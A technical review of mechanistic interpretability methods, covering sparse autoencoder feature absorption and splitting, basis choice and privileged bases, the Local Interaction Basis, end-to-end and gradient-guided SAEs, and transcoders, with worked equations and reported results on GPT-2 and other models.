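Feature absorption has been reproduced with artificial data. A parent feature was present on 25 per cent of inputs, and a child feature was present on 5 per cent, always together with the parent. With one latent for each feature, total latent activation averages $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30$ per input. The SAE instead learned a child latent that also contained the parent's direction, and a parent latent that stayed off whenever the child was present. If decoder columns have length one, this lowers the average to $0.20 + 0.05 \times 1.41 = 0.27$, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

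Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measurements cover only first letters and depend on thresholds they chose by hand, so the exact rates mean little for other features. But absorption adds edges to a circuit, because a later feature that depends on the first letter needs an edge from "starts with S", another from "short", and one from every other latent that has absorbed part of the information.

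Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved that in a dictionary that minimises the objective, no latent can be active only when another one is, unless the two have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a latent for all dogs and another for labradors. It can split "dog" into one latent per breed, or let the breed latents absorb it, leaving a "dog" latent that is active only for breeds without their own latent. The proof applies to an ideal dictionary without the limits of a real encoder, but when Dorrell checked an SAE trained on GPT-2, none of 14 million pairs of latents violated this condition on text like its training data.

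A wider dictionary does not help, because if two latents are active on the same activation, a new latent in the direction of that activation can replace them with less total strength. Splitting can therefore continue until every activation has its own latent, the extreme that Gao and colleagues described, except that activations along the same ray can share one. So a missing "dog" latent is not evidence that the network lacks a feature for dogs.

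### Elephants, animals and double counting

Suppose a later feature responds to any animal, but the dictionary has split "animal" into "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and hundreds of others. The later feature then needs an edge from each of them. Ameisen and colleagues deal with this in their circuit diagrams by grouping related latents into a "supernode".

Bushnaq argued in a separate post that putting both "animal" and "elephant" in the dictionary can count the same part of the activation twice, even though some later circuits may use the general feature and others the specific one. His example is a network with features for 1,000 animals, all of which lie in a 50-dimensional space whose dimensions correspond to attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits look up facts about elephants, while others use the size feature, which may also apply to houses and economies.

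If $f_i$ is the direction for animal $i$ and $c_i$ its strength, and $f'_j$ and $c'_j$ are the direction and strength of attribute $j$, then the activation is

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j f'_j$$

Each sum equals the whole activation $a$, so a dictionary with all 1,050 features at their true strengths produces $2a$. Halving every strength corrects the total, but then no latent has the value that the network's circuits read. A circuit for elephant facts would get half its input from the elephant latent and the other half from the 50 attributes.

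With a dictionary of animals, the elephant circuit has one edge and the size circuit has 1,000. With a dictionary of attributes, the elephant circuit has 50 edges and the size circuit has one. If the dictionary includes both animals and attributes, each at half strength, the elephant circuit has 51 edges and the size circuit has 1,001. The graph for a single prompt would be smaller, because only a few animals are active at a time.

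Some readers replied that an elephant in this example is just a combination of attributes, so the attributes are the real features. Bushnaq answered that some circuits depend on the elephant direction, and that nobody could recognise those circuits in a graph of attributes. Every feature is also a combination of neurons, but that does not make neurons a good description. He expected the problem to remain if animals also had partly independent directions, though he had not worked this out in detail.

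The example shows that a network could work this way, and Bushnaq guesses that language models often do, because there is little reason for their many circuits to share a basis. If so, no single dictionary will make all the circuits in a layer simple. He suggested first splitting the network's weights into circuits, then using those circuits to identify the features, an approach known as parameter decomposition.

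### Correcting SAEs or replacing them

Several readers of Chughtai and Bushnaq's argument thought it called for improving SAEs, not giving up on them. One pointed out that a "red square" latent still shows that the network represents red things and squares, and doubted that any one way of dividing them was the network's own. Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that one could defend neurons in the same way, since every feature is a combination of neurons and the neurons lose no information. The purpose of a dictionary is to find the right combinations. The reader replied that it is much easier to start from "red square" than from raw neurons. That seems right, and such latents may be enough for someone who only wants to know which concepts a network represents, but someone who wants a readable circuit still has to deal with the extra edges.

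Researchers have made progress on splitting and absorption. *Tree SAE (2026)* treats splitting, absorption and combinations such as "red triangle" as faults, and trains latents that form a hierarchy. *C²R (2026)* attributes splitting and absorption to objectives that score the sparsity of each activation separately, and reports that rewarding consistency across inputs reduces both without harming reconstruction. An earlier design, the Matryoshka SAE, nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. In a comparison of more than 200 dictionaries discussed by Shi and colleagues, widening from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction for every design but worsened absorption for all except the Matryoshka SAE.

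These corrections produce latents closer to the categories that people expect, which the network may not use. Shi and colleagues note that the nesting in a Matryoshka SAE supplies a hierarchy in advance and does not show that the network uses one. Chughtai and Bushnaq likewise argue that designing the objective to prefer separate latents for colour and shape would be cheating, because researchers would need to know beforehand that the network reads the two separately. That objective would give the wrong answer for a network that stores a fact about each combination of colour and shape.

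Another objection was that experiments can show which features a network uses. If suppressing a latent never changes the output, the network probably does not need it. This test works well for unused patterns, like the direction that took up 593 latents. It is less useful when the dictionary has divided a real feature in the wrong place. Suppressing "red square" affects everything that depends on red or on squares, so the latent appears to be used. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that any direction close enough to a real feature will have effects, and that researchers do not know what effects the real feature should have.

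They agreed that they had not proved that starting from activations must fail, but they claimed that choosing good features very likely requires some information about how the network uses them. They also doubted that the basic forms of existing methods that use such information, including transcoders, could handle all four cases. For example, if a layer only rotates the curve of data points, the same curve is present before and after the layer, and a transcoder trained to predict the output from the input could still divide the curve into latents that correspond to nothing in the computation.

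## Can any circuit be made simple by changing the basis?

An SAE's training objective ignores the circuit. The opposite approach, choosing features only to simplify the circuit, fails because enough freedom over the basis can make even a complicated network's circuit look trivial.

### One layer, two sets of axes

Take a layer that multiplies an activation of two numbers by the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

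A linear map takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs $3x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 3x_2$. If the features are $x_1$ and $x_2$, each output depends on both, so the circuit has four edges. In this basis, the input $(1, 0)$ has one active feature.

Now describe the input and the output using the directions $u = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, which are the original axes turned by 45 degrees. The layer stretches these directions without mixing them:

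$$Wu = 4u, \qquad Wv = 2v$$

The circuit now has only two edges, of strength 4 and 2. Such a layer is called diagonal because all the non-zero entries of its matrix lie on the diagonal. But the input $(1,0)$ has become $0.71u + 0.71v$, which has two active features instead of one. If most inputs lie along the original axes, the change of basis simplifies the circuit but makes the activations denser. It makes the activations sparser as well if most inputs lie along $u$ or $v$.

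Suppose a second layer follows, with the matrix

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

This layer is diagonal in the original axes, but it has four edges in the new ones. For example, $Vu = 1.5u - 0.5v$, so $u$ connects to both $u$ and $v$. The two layers have six edges in total with either set of axes.

Using different orthonormal axes (directions of length one, at right angles to each other) for the input, the middle and the output hardly helps. $W$ can be diagonal only if the middle axes are $u$ and $v$, and $V$ can be diagonal only if they are the original axes, whatever the input and output axes are. So no orthonormal middle basis makes both layers diagonal, and the smallest possible total is five edges.

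### How to make every layer trivial

The obstacle disappears if any invertible basis is allowed. We can use the vectors that $W$ produces from $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which are $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, as the middle basis. We can then use the vectors that $V$ produces from those, which are $(3,2)$ and $(1,6)$, as the output basis. In these bases, one unit of the first input feature produces one unit of the first middle feature, which produces one unit of the first output feature. The same holds for the second feature, so each layer is the identity, which copies its input.

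| Bases | Edges in $W$ | Edges in $V$ | Active features at input, middle and output for $(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes throughout | 4 | 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
| $u$ and $v$ throughout | 2 | 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| A basis tailored to each place | 2 | 2 | 1, 1, 1 |

The tailored bases do at least as well as the others on every count, although they explain nothing. The same construction works for a chain of any length. If the layers multiply by invertible matrices $W_1, W_2, \dots, W_L$, let the columns of $B_l$ be the basis after layer $l$, and set

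$$B_0 = I, \qquad B_l = W_l W_{l-1} \cdots W_1$$

In these bases, the matrix of layer $l$ is $B_l^{-1} W_l B_{l-1} = I$. Every layer is a list of one-to-one edges of strength 1, and the last basis contains the product of all the weights. To get the network's output, we have to multiply by that basis, so the step meant only to change coordinates does the network's whole computation.

This is the matrix version of Lewis's artificial predicate, which makes any theory short by hiding its content in one word.

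### What limits the choice of basis

One safeguard is to fix the inputs and outputs. A language model reads tokens and produces a score for each possible next token, and an explanation has to connect those, not invented combinations of them. In the example, the network as a whole multiplies by

$$VW = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 2 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the input and output keep their original axes, no invertible change of the middle basis brings the total below six edges. If one layer has only two edges, it only relabels and rescales its inputs, so the other layer needs four edges, one for each entry of the product. Otherwise, each layer has at least three edges.

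Fixing the input and output bases still leaves the middle basis free, but this freedom may be harmless in a purely linear network. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that linear steps "do not cost anything", because they pass variables on without computing anything new from them. One linear layer can do anything that two can, so there may be no separate middle computation that a choice of features could misdescribe.

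Another safeguard is to make several layers share a basis, which is natural in a transformer because all its layers share the residual stream. *ARO* (2026) shows that one can rotate the stream of a standard transformer without changing its function, but only by jointly rotating all the matrices that read from or write to it. If each depth uses a different basis, the circuit description needs another table of edges to translate the stream's old contents into the new basis, where a shared basis would need only a simple copy.

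One could also penalize the features, but not every penalty would exclude the tailored bases. Penalizing the number of active features would discourage the use of $u$ and $v$ for inputs like $(1,0)$, but it would not discourage the tailored bases, which have the fewest active features in the table. Restricting the encoder to one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinear function would not discourage them either, since one multiplication is enough to compute them. Excluding them would require penalizing the length of each feature's definition in terms of the inputs or outputs.

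### Nonlinearities and privileged bases

Real networks also apply nonlinear functions to individual neurons, and after a change of basis these functions generally no longer act on each coordinate separately. ReLU has two edges in the original axes, one per neuron, but four in the $u$ and $v$ axes, because each output depends on both inputs. For example, ReLU turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. In the $u$ and $v$ axes, that input is $1.41v$ and the output is $0.71u + 0.71v$, so $v$, the only feature active in the input, has activated $u$.

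Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of basis can pass through a nonlinear function $\sigma$. They looked for invertible matrices $A$ for which some invertible $B$ satisfies

$$\sigma(Ax) = B\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

Any invertible $A$ works if $\sigma$ is the identity, but if $\sigma$ is ReLU, $A$ can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. The tailored bases therefore can't pass through a ReLU layer. Between two ReLU layers, the neurons on either side act like the fixed inputs and outputs of the linear example.

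Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when the network's design makes the basis directions special, as ReLU does for neurons. Experiments confirm that the neuron axes matter. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) took an image classifier with 92 per cent accuracy, randomly rotated the inputs to one layer's nonlinearity, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. They then did the same at each later layer in turn. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the network lost about as much accuracy as when the frozen layers were left untrained. When Godfrey and colleagues instead reordered and rescaled the neurons in a similar network, retraining recovered much more of the accuracy.

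Elhage and colleagues stress that features need not line up with a privileged basis, and under superposition most of them cannot. Training also doesn't produce a unique set of neurons. When Brown and colleagues matched the neurons of separately trained networks as well as they could, the match hardly improved as the networks became wider.

The residual stream should have no privileged basis, because every layer reads from and writes to it through a matrix. In practice, some of its coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) took a model with 200 million parameters, inserted fixed random rotations wherever a layer read from or wrote to the stream, and trained the model again. It performed just as well, but the stream's coordinate axes were no longer privileged.

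A suspected cause of the large coordinates is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the axes in which the weights are stored. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* supports this: in a small language model, replacing Adam with ordinary gradient descent removed the large coordinates. In a simpler problem of recovering a matrix from measurements, *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that rotating the internal axes changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size but did not change gradient descent's solution. The large coordinates therefore seem to be a by-product of training, and they are poor evidence about which features the model computes with, since a model can work without them.

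### The Local Interaction Basis

Before the argument with Chughtai described in the previous section, Bushnaq had helped develop a method that chooses a basis by its connections. The method, presented in *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, May 2024), starts at the last layer and works backwards, so that each layer's basis can depend on the next one's.

The method first finds the principal components of a layer's activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. It drops directions with almost no variation and rescales the rest to have equal variance. Any rotation of the basis then keeps its features uncorrelated and their variances equal.

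The next step uses that freedom to simplify the connections. For every input $x$ in a dataset of size $N$, the method computes the Jacobian $J(x)$ of the next layer's features with respect to the rescaled directions, and forms

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x J(x)^\top J(x)$$

The new axes are the directions that $M$ stretches without mixing, known as the right singular vectors of the combined Jacobians. For the matrix $W$, with inputs that are already uncorrelated and of equal variance, the Jacobian is $W$ everywhere and

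$$M = W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 6 \\ 6 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

$M$ multiplies $u$ by 16 and $v$ by 4. The square roots, 4 and 2, are the strengths of the two edges found earlier. The method drops directions that have no effect on the next layer and scales the others by their effect.

In a purely linear network, this procedure makes every layer diagonal. This works even for $W$ followed by $V$, because the rescaling produces non-orthonormal bases. In a nonlinear network, the Jacobian varies with the input, and Bushnaq and colleagues offer the combined axes only as a guess at the sparsest ones.

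Finally, they draw a graph of the interactions between features. For each input, they compute an edge's strength by multiplying the source feature's value by the average derivative of the target feature with respect to it, taken as the whole activation grows from zero to its actual value. Averaging along this path captures some effects that a derivative at a single point would miss. They then combine these strengths over the dataset. To measure how sparse the graph is, they delete edges, weakest first, until the network's performance falls below a threshold.

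### Results on small networks and language models

The simplest test was addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five small transformers on it from different random starting points. The one with the simplest graph needed 133 edges across the attention layer and 82 across the MLP to keep 99.9 per cent accuracy. The new basis needed fewer edges than principal components alone across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP in only three.

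The new basis was better than principal components at leaving out unused directions. Between attention and the MLP, about 14 principal components across the five models seemed to have no effect on later layers, compared with three features of the new basis. Chughtai and Bushnaq later argued that SAEs also include directions that later layers don't use. The new basis's features were not clearly easier to interpret. Transformers solve this task with waves of a few frequencies, and the new basis was not consistently better at giving each frequency its own features.

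The results were clearer for five small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. About 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. The two hidden layers had 60 neurons each, so fully connecting them would take 3,600 edges. The new basis needed fewer edges than principal components at every layer in every network.

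It also represented the distinction between animals and vehicles with a single direction at each layer, whereas principal components spread it over several. When the researchers set this feature to its average value for the image's true category, accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. The gain is good evidence that later layers use the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles, but it does not mean the network became a better classifier, because the correction used the true label. These networks were also weak and probably relied on simple cues such as hue and brightness.

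The method failed on language models. In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could delete 80 to 95 per cent of edges before the model's prediction loss rose by 0.1, which they considered a relatively large increase. They could delete almost as many using principal components. Even 5 per cent of all possible edges between two sets of 768 features is about 29,000 edges. Most of the directions they examined had no clear meaning. A few features tracked a token's position in the text, but principal components found these too. One direction responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but that did not explain its moderate activations.

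In a much smaller model trained on children's stories, the new basis was consistently sparser than principal components. The researchers used more data to compute that basis, so too little data may partly explain the poor result on GPT-2. They judged that even a similar improvement would not have made GPT-2's graph usable.

A reader of *The Local Interaction Basis*, Apollo Research's forum post about the work, wondered whether the derivatives had missed important connections in attention, where a small change in the input sometimes has no effect. According to the reply, evaluating derivatives along a whole path had given similar results, and the failure was due to the number of features.

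The Local Interaction Basis allows no more features than the activation has dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this limit to test a simpler alternative to superposition, but afterwards suspected that it was wrong for language models. Elhage and colleagues' toy network, which stores five features in two dimensions, shows how the limit can complicate a circuit. If five later neurons each read a different one of those features, a basis of two directions needs at least eight edges, while a dictionary of five features needs only five. The difference would be far greater in a large model with many more features than dimensions.

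Later researchers removed this limit. Farnik and colleagues still used the Jacobian as a guide, but for training SAEs, which don't have the limit. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) decomposes the network's parameters instead of finding a basis for its activations. It trains the weight components so that each is simple and as few as possible are needed to explain each input.

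## What changes when features are trained on the model's output?

In May 2024, the same month as the Local Interaction Basis, Braun, Taylor and colleagues proposed another way to find the features a model uses in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They kept the SAE's wide dictionary, but instead of training the SAE to copy an activation, they trained it to produce a substitute that leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

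### How an end-to-end SAE learns

Training runs the model twice on each piece of text. The first run gives $y$, the model's probabilities for the next token. In the second, the SAE's output replaces the activation at one layer, and the remaining layers turn it into altered probabilities $\hat{y}$. Training then adjusts the SAE, but not the model, to minimise

$$\text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \qquad \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) = \sum_i \hat{y}_i \log \frac{\hat{y}_i}{y_i}$$

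The second term is the usual sparsity penalty. The first, the KL divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only when they match. If there were only two possible tokens and the SAE changed their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each, the KL divergence would be 0.22.

This loss ignores reconstruction errors that don't change the model's output, as in the ten-neuron layer that computes $x^2$. The rest of that network uses only the direction with weights 1, 2, 2, …, 2, so one latent is enough. When $x = 10$, the neurons hold 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. If the latent writes 2.7 to the first neuron and 5.4 to each of the others, the output is still 100, although the squared reconstruction error is 30 per cent of the activation's squared length. An ordinary SAE would use more latents to reduce that error.

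A deep network offers more room for such substitutions, and Braun and colleagues saw a risk in this. The SAE might reach the right prediction by a route that the model does not normally take, for instance by exploiting a transformation in a later layer that usually serves another purpose. They therefore also trained a variant, the downstream SAE, that has to match the activations at later layers too. If the SAE sits at layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ are the original and altered activations at layer $k$, the loss becomes

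$$\text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

The sum leaves out layer $l$ so that the SAE can discard information there that the model does not need. This freedom is limited because layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever the SAE drops will usually be missing at the next layer too. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the extra term may make the SAE learn some less important features.

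### Results on GPT-2

Braun and colleagues trained all three kinds of SAE on the residual stream of GPT-2 small before layers 2, 6 and 10. Each SAE started with 46,080 latents. The table compares SAEs that damage the model's predictions by similar amounts. GPT-2's own loss on this text is 3.139.

| Layer | SAE | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
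| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | Downstream | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Ordinary | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | Downstream | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

The ordinary SAEs needed at least about twice as many active latents as the end-to-end SAEs. They did not catch up when Braun and colleagues gave them wider dictionaries or more text, even though most of the training settings had been chosen to suit them. A much smaller model trained on children's stories gave similar results. The difference in the total number of latents is weaker evidence, because raising the learning rate reduced that number for every kind of SAE. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

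The plain end-to-end SAE reconstructed activations badly at its own layer and every later one. Part of the error was that its outputs were too short. At layer 6, they averaged 31 per cent of the original length for tokens after the first, compared with 56 per cent for the downstream SAE and 92 per cent for the ordinary one. Shortened activations can still lead to similar predictions because the model rescales the stream before each layer uses it. But the plain SAE remained the worst at later layers even after a correction for length. The downstream SAE's error in those layers was almost the same as the ordinary SAE's.

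Two ordinary SAEs trained from different random seeds learned similar latents, and so did two downstream SAEs, but two plain end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones. Many dictionaries can therefore produce nearly the same predictions, so matching the output does not determine which dictionary is learned.

To measure interpretability, Braun and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo describe about 200 latents from each SAE, then had GPT-3.5 predict the latents' activity from those descriptions. Downstream and ordinary SAEs with similar L0 scored the same. Among SAEs with a similar increase in loss, the downstream latents scored higher at layers 2 and 6 and about the same at layer 10.

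The downstream SAE also seemed to split features less. The ordinary SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases like "led by", "stop by" and "killed by", while the downstream SAE had latents that responded to "by" or "from" in many contexts. The earlier example of an ordinary SAE that had hundreds of latents for an unused direction also comes from these experiments, at layer 10. When Braun and colleagues replaced the activation's value along that direction with values from other text, the model's predictions changed less than when they did the same for any other of the first 30 principal components.

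### Did the results hold up?

End-to-end SAEs did well on the quantity they were trained to improve. Braun and colleagues defend this by arguing that an explanation should account for as much of the model's performance as possible. But other tests are needed to tell whether the latents are better, and the results on those tests have been less favourable.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested the layer 6 SAEs by adding the direction of an inactive latent to an activation and measuring how much the predictions changed. They expected end-to-end latents to have the largest effects, but at an L0 of about 30, the plain end-to-end latents had the smallest, and the downstream latents had no larger effects than the ordinary ones. They suspect that end-to-end directions are spread more evenly through activation space, including parts to which the model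 is less sensitive. They also warn that equal L0 may be an unfair basis for comparison. The result is evidence against the claim that end-to-end latents are more important, but it doesn't refute the claim, because a latent could matter when it is active and still have little effect when added where it does not belong.

A short fine-tuning at the end of training can provide much of the gain. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained ordinary SAEs and added the KL divergence to the reconstruction error only for the last 25 million of 500 million tokens. This removed 20 to 50 per cent of the increase in loss that the SAEs caused. On Gemma 2 2B, the fine-tuned SAEs matched or beat SAEs trained end-to-end from the start when 40, 80 or 160 latents were active, but did worse with 20. With 160 active latents, even training on reconstruction alone was about as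 good as end-to-end training.

Karvonen also found that a rank-2 update, a very restricted change to the SAE's weights, gave more than half the benefit of fine-tuning. This suggests that an ordinary SAE's latents are mostly adequate for predicting the output and share an error that is simple to correct. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the SAE fixed and adjusts the model instead. That also reduces the loss, but the latents then describe a slightly different model from the one the researcher wanted to explain.

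On SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs scored clearly lower than the others on several measures, despite a similar effect on the model's loss. They showed more feature absorption and were worse at changing one fact about a thing, such as a city's location, without disturbing others, such as the language spoken there. One possible cause is that end-to-end training has to process text in order, whereas ordinary training can shuffle activations from many texts. Karvonen also suggests that the latents may be closer to what the model uses but harder for people to interpret, which the benchmark cannot rule out. Unlike the 2024 end-to-end SAEs, these included reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer in their loss.

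*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, decomposes weights rather than activations. It reports that methods trained end to end are less robust than its parameter decomposition when the evaluation differs from the training procedure. The 2024 finding that fewer active latents can preserve the same predictions still holds, at least for very sparse dictionaries, but it is now weak evidence that those latents are the model's own features.

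### Choosing latents by their gradients

A gradient can estimate a latent's effect on the output without a substitute activation. Anthropic's interpretability team proposed this in April 2024, a month before end-to-end SAEs, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Their reasoning was that a feature is a representation of the input and also an action on the output, and should be sparse in both roles. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's prediction loss, the derivative of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to a latent, multiplied by the latent's strength, estimates how much the latent contributes to that loss. This is its attribution. The proposal adds two terms to the ordinary SAE objective:

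$$\lVert x-\hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z \rVert_1 + \alpha \lVert z \odot \nabla_z \mathcal{L} \rVert_1 + \beta\,\lvert (x-\hat{x})\cdot\nabla_x \mathcal{L} \rvert$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The $\alpha$ term favors having only a few latents with large attributions on each token, and the $\beta$ term penalizes reconstruction errors that seem to affect the prediction. In a circuit, the $\alpha$ term therefore favors few edges from the latents to the final loss, but it ignores edges between latents at different layers. The team briefly tried this method on a one-layer transformer and got features that looked about as good as ordinary ones, a result they considered inconclusive.

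Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, left the reconstruction loss alone and used gradients to choose which latents could be active. They first confirmed that the size of a reconstruction error is a poor guide to its consequences: depending on its direction, the effect of a change to an activation could vary by a factor of up to 1,000. Their gradient SAE ranks each latent by

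$$z_i\,\bigl(1 + \beta\,\lvert d_i \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L} \rvert\bigr)$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, and keeps the $k$ highest. They set $\beta$ to 100,000, and a typical value of the product inside the bars was about 0.000025. A latent at strength 1 with a typical gradient therefore scores 3.5, and outranks a latent at strength 3 with no effect on the loss.

In GPT-2, gradient SAEs increased the model's loss slightly less than TopK SAEs did at the same sparsity. Adding a gradient latent's direction to the activation raised the probability of the tokens it pointed towards by more than five times as much, on average, as adding a TopK latent's direction did, mainly because fewer gradient latents had no effect. Three human raters found gradient and TopK latents about equally interpretable, and end-to-end latents slightly less so. This differs from the automated scores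 of Braun and colleagues, but they compared ordinary SAEs with the downstream variant.

Researchers can also use attributions to choose which latents to keep from one training run to the next. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) trained a nested dictionary of about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and selected the smallest set responsible for 90 per cent of the attribution in its innermost part. They then froze the encoder directions of that set, retrained everything else, and repeated the process. After seven rounds, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two. Dictionaries built around these latents had less absorption and did better on some other SAEBench tests, but their latents were much harder to interpret when very few were active.

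When Martin-Linares and Ling replaced the core with 197 random directions, those directions almost fell out of use during training. They concluded that selecting the core by attribution is essential. But they did not test a core of trained latents chosen another way, such as by how often the latents activate, so the comparison shows only that the core is better than random directions. The core's persistence is also not the same as agreement between independent runs, because each round inherited its directions from the one before.

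*ScopeSAE* (2026) uses gradient-based attribution at an earlier stage, to select the activations the SAE is trained on. For each token, it finds the layer whose activation contributes most to the prediction of the next token, and trains the SAE on that activation. The gradient does not determine how the SAE divides these activations into latents.

### Edges between latents

Training on the output removes patterns that the model does not use, but it does not determine how to divide the information that the model does use. In the example of ten colours and ten shapes, the combined and separate dictionaries would both have a KL divergence of zero and no error at any later layer. The sparsity penalty would therefore favour "red square" over "red" and "square" in both kinds of end-to-end SAE, even if the network reads colour and shape separately. For the same reason, the output loss does not prevent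 absorption.

End-to-end training could still make circuits smaller by reducing the number of nodes. If SAEs at two places in a model both have an L0 of 69.4, as the ordinary SAE did at layer 6, their active latents can have at most about 4,800 edges between them on a typical token. If both have the downstream SAE's L0 of 36.8, the maximum is about 1,350. These are upper limits, so the downstream SAEs could still produce a circuit with more edges if their latents are more densely connected.

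Nobody seems to have published a measurement of circuit size in end-to-end latents. Braun and colleagues built no circuits. Karvonen did not test whether fine-tuning helps with circuit analysis, but expected it to, because the part of an activation that an SAE misses is often among the most important nodes. For SAE latents in general, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that task circuits in Gemma 2 2B have an average of 226 nodes when built from latents and 2,242 when built from neurons, not counting edges.

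## How do transcoders simplify circuits?

End-to-end training changes which latents an SAE learns, but not the layers that connect them. A researcher still has to work through an MLP's neurons to find out how the latents before it produce the latents after it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) develops an earlier suggestion by other researchers to replace the MLP with a layer whose connections are easier to read.

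### The neurons in between

An SAE latent's direction usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Suppose that raising latent A by 1 raises the inputs of three neurons by 1 each, and that latent B, after the MLP, adds up their outputs with weights 1, −2 and 3. The derivative of B with respect to A is $1 - 2 = -1$ when only the first two neurons are on, and $1 + 3 = 4$ when only the first and third are on. A therefore suppresses B on some inputs and promotes it on others. A real MLP has thousands of neurons, so the derivative can take many more values.

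A researcher can still measure the edge on one input. In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, such a test shows that a latent for Polish surnames activates a latent after the MLP, but not whether English surnames would do the same or whether Polish surnames sometimes have no effect. Averaging over many inputs gives a more general answer but loses information about individual inputs.

### How a transcoder works

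A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE. The difference is that it receives the MLP's input $x$ and has to predict the MLP's output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Each latent $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it writes to the residual stream. When latent $i$ is active at strength $z_i$, it adds $z_i d_i$ to the stream. This contribution is still there when a transcoder in a later layer reads the stream. Latent $j$ in that layer takes the dot product of the stream with $e_j$. Leaving normalisation aside, the part of its input that comes directly from latent $i$ is

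$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The activity $z_i$ depends on the text, but the product in brackets depends only on the trained weights.

For example, suppose latents A and C in an early layer have decoder vectors $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, and latent B in a later layer has encoder vector $(2, 1)$ and bias −5. The fixed weight from A to B is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, and the weight from C to B is $1.6 - 0.6 = 1$. If A is active at strength 3 and C is off, B receives 6 from A and, after the bias, activates at strength 1. If A is at 1 and C is at 2, B receives 2 from each and stays off. The edge from A falls from 6 to 2 only because A is less active. The nonlinearity is now in B's ReLU, where it doesn't affect the weights.

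A latent can also affect latents on later tokens through attention heads. A head multiplies the information it copies by a fixed matrix and by an attention score that depends on the text. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the score as a constant, and the rest of the calculation works as before.

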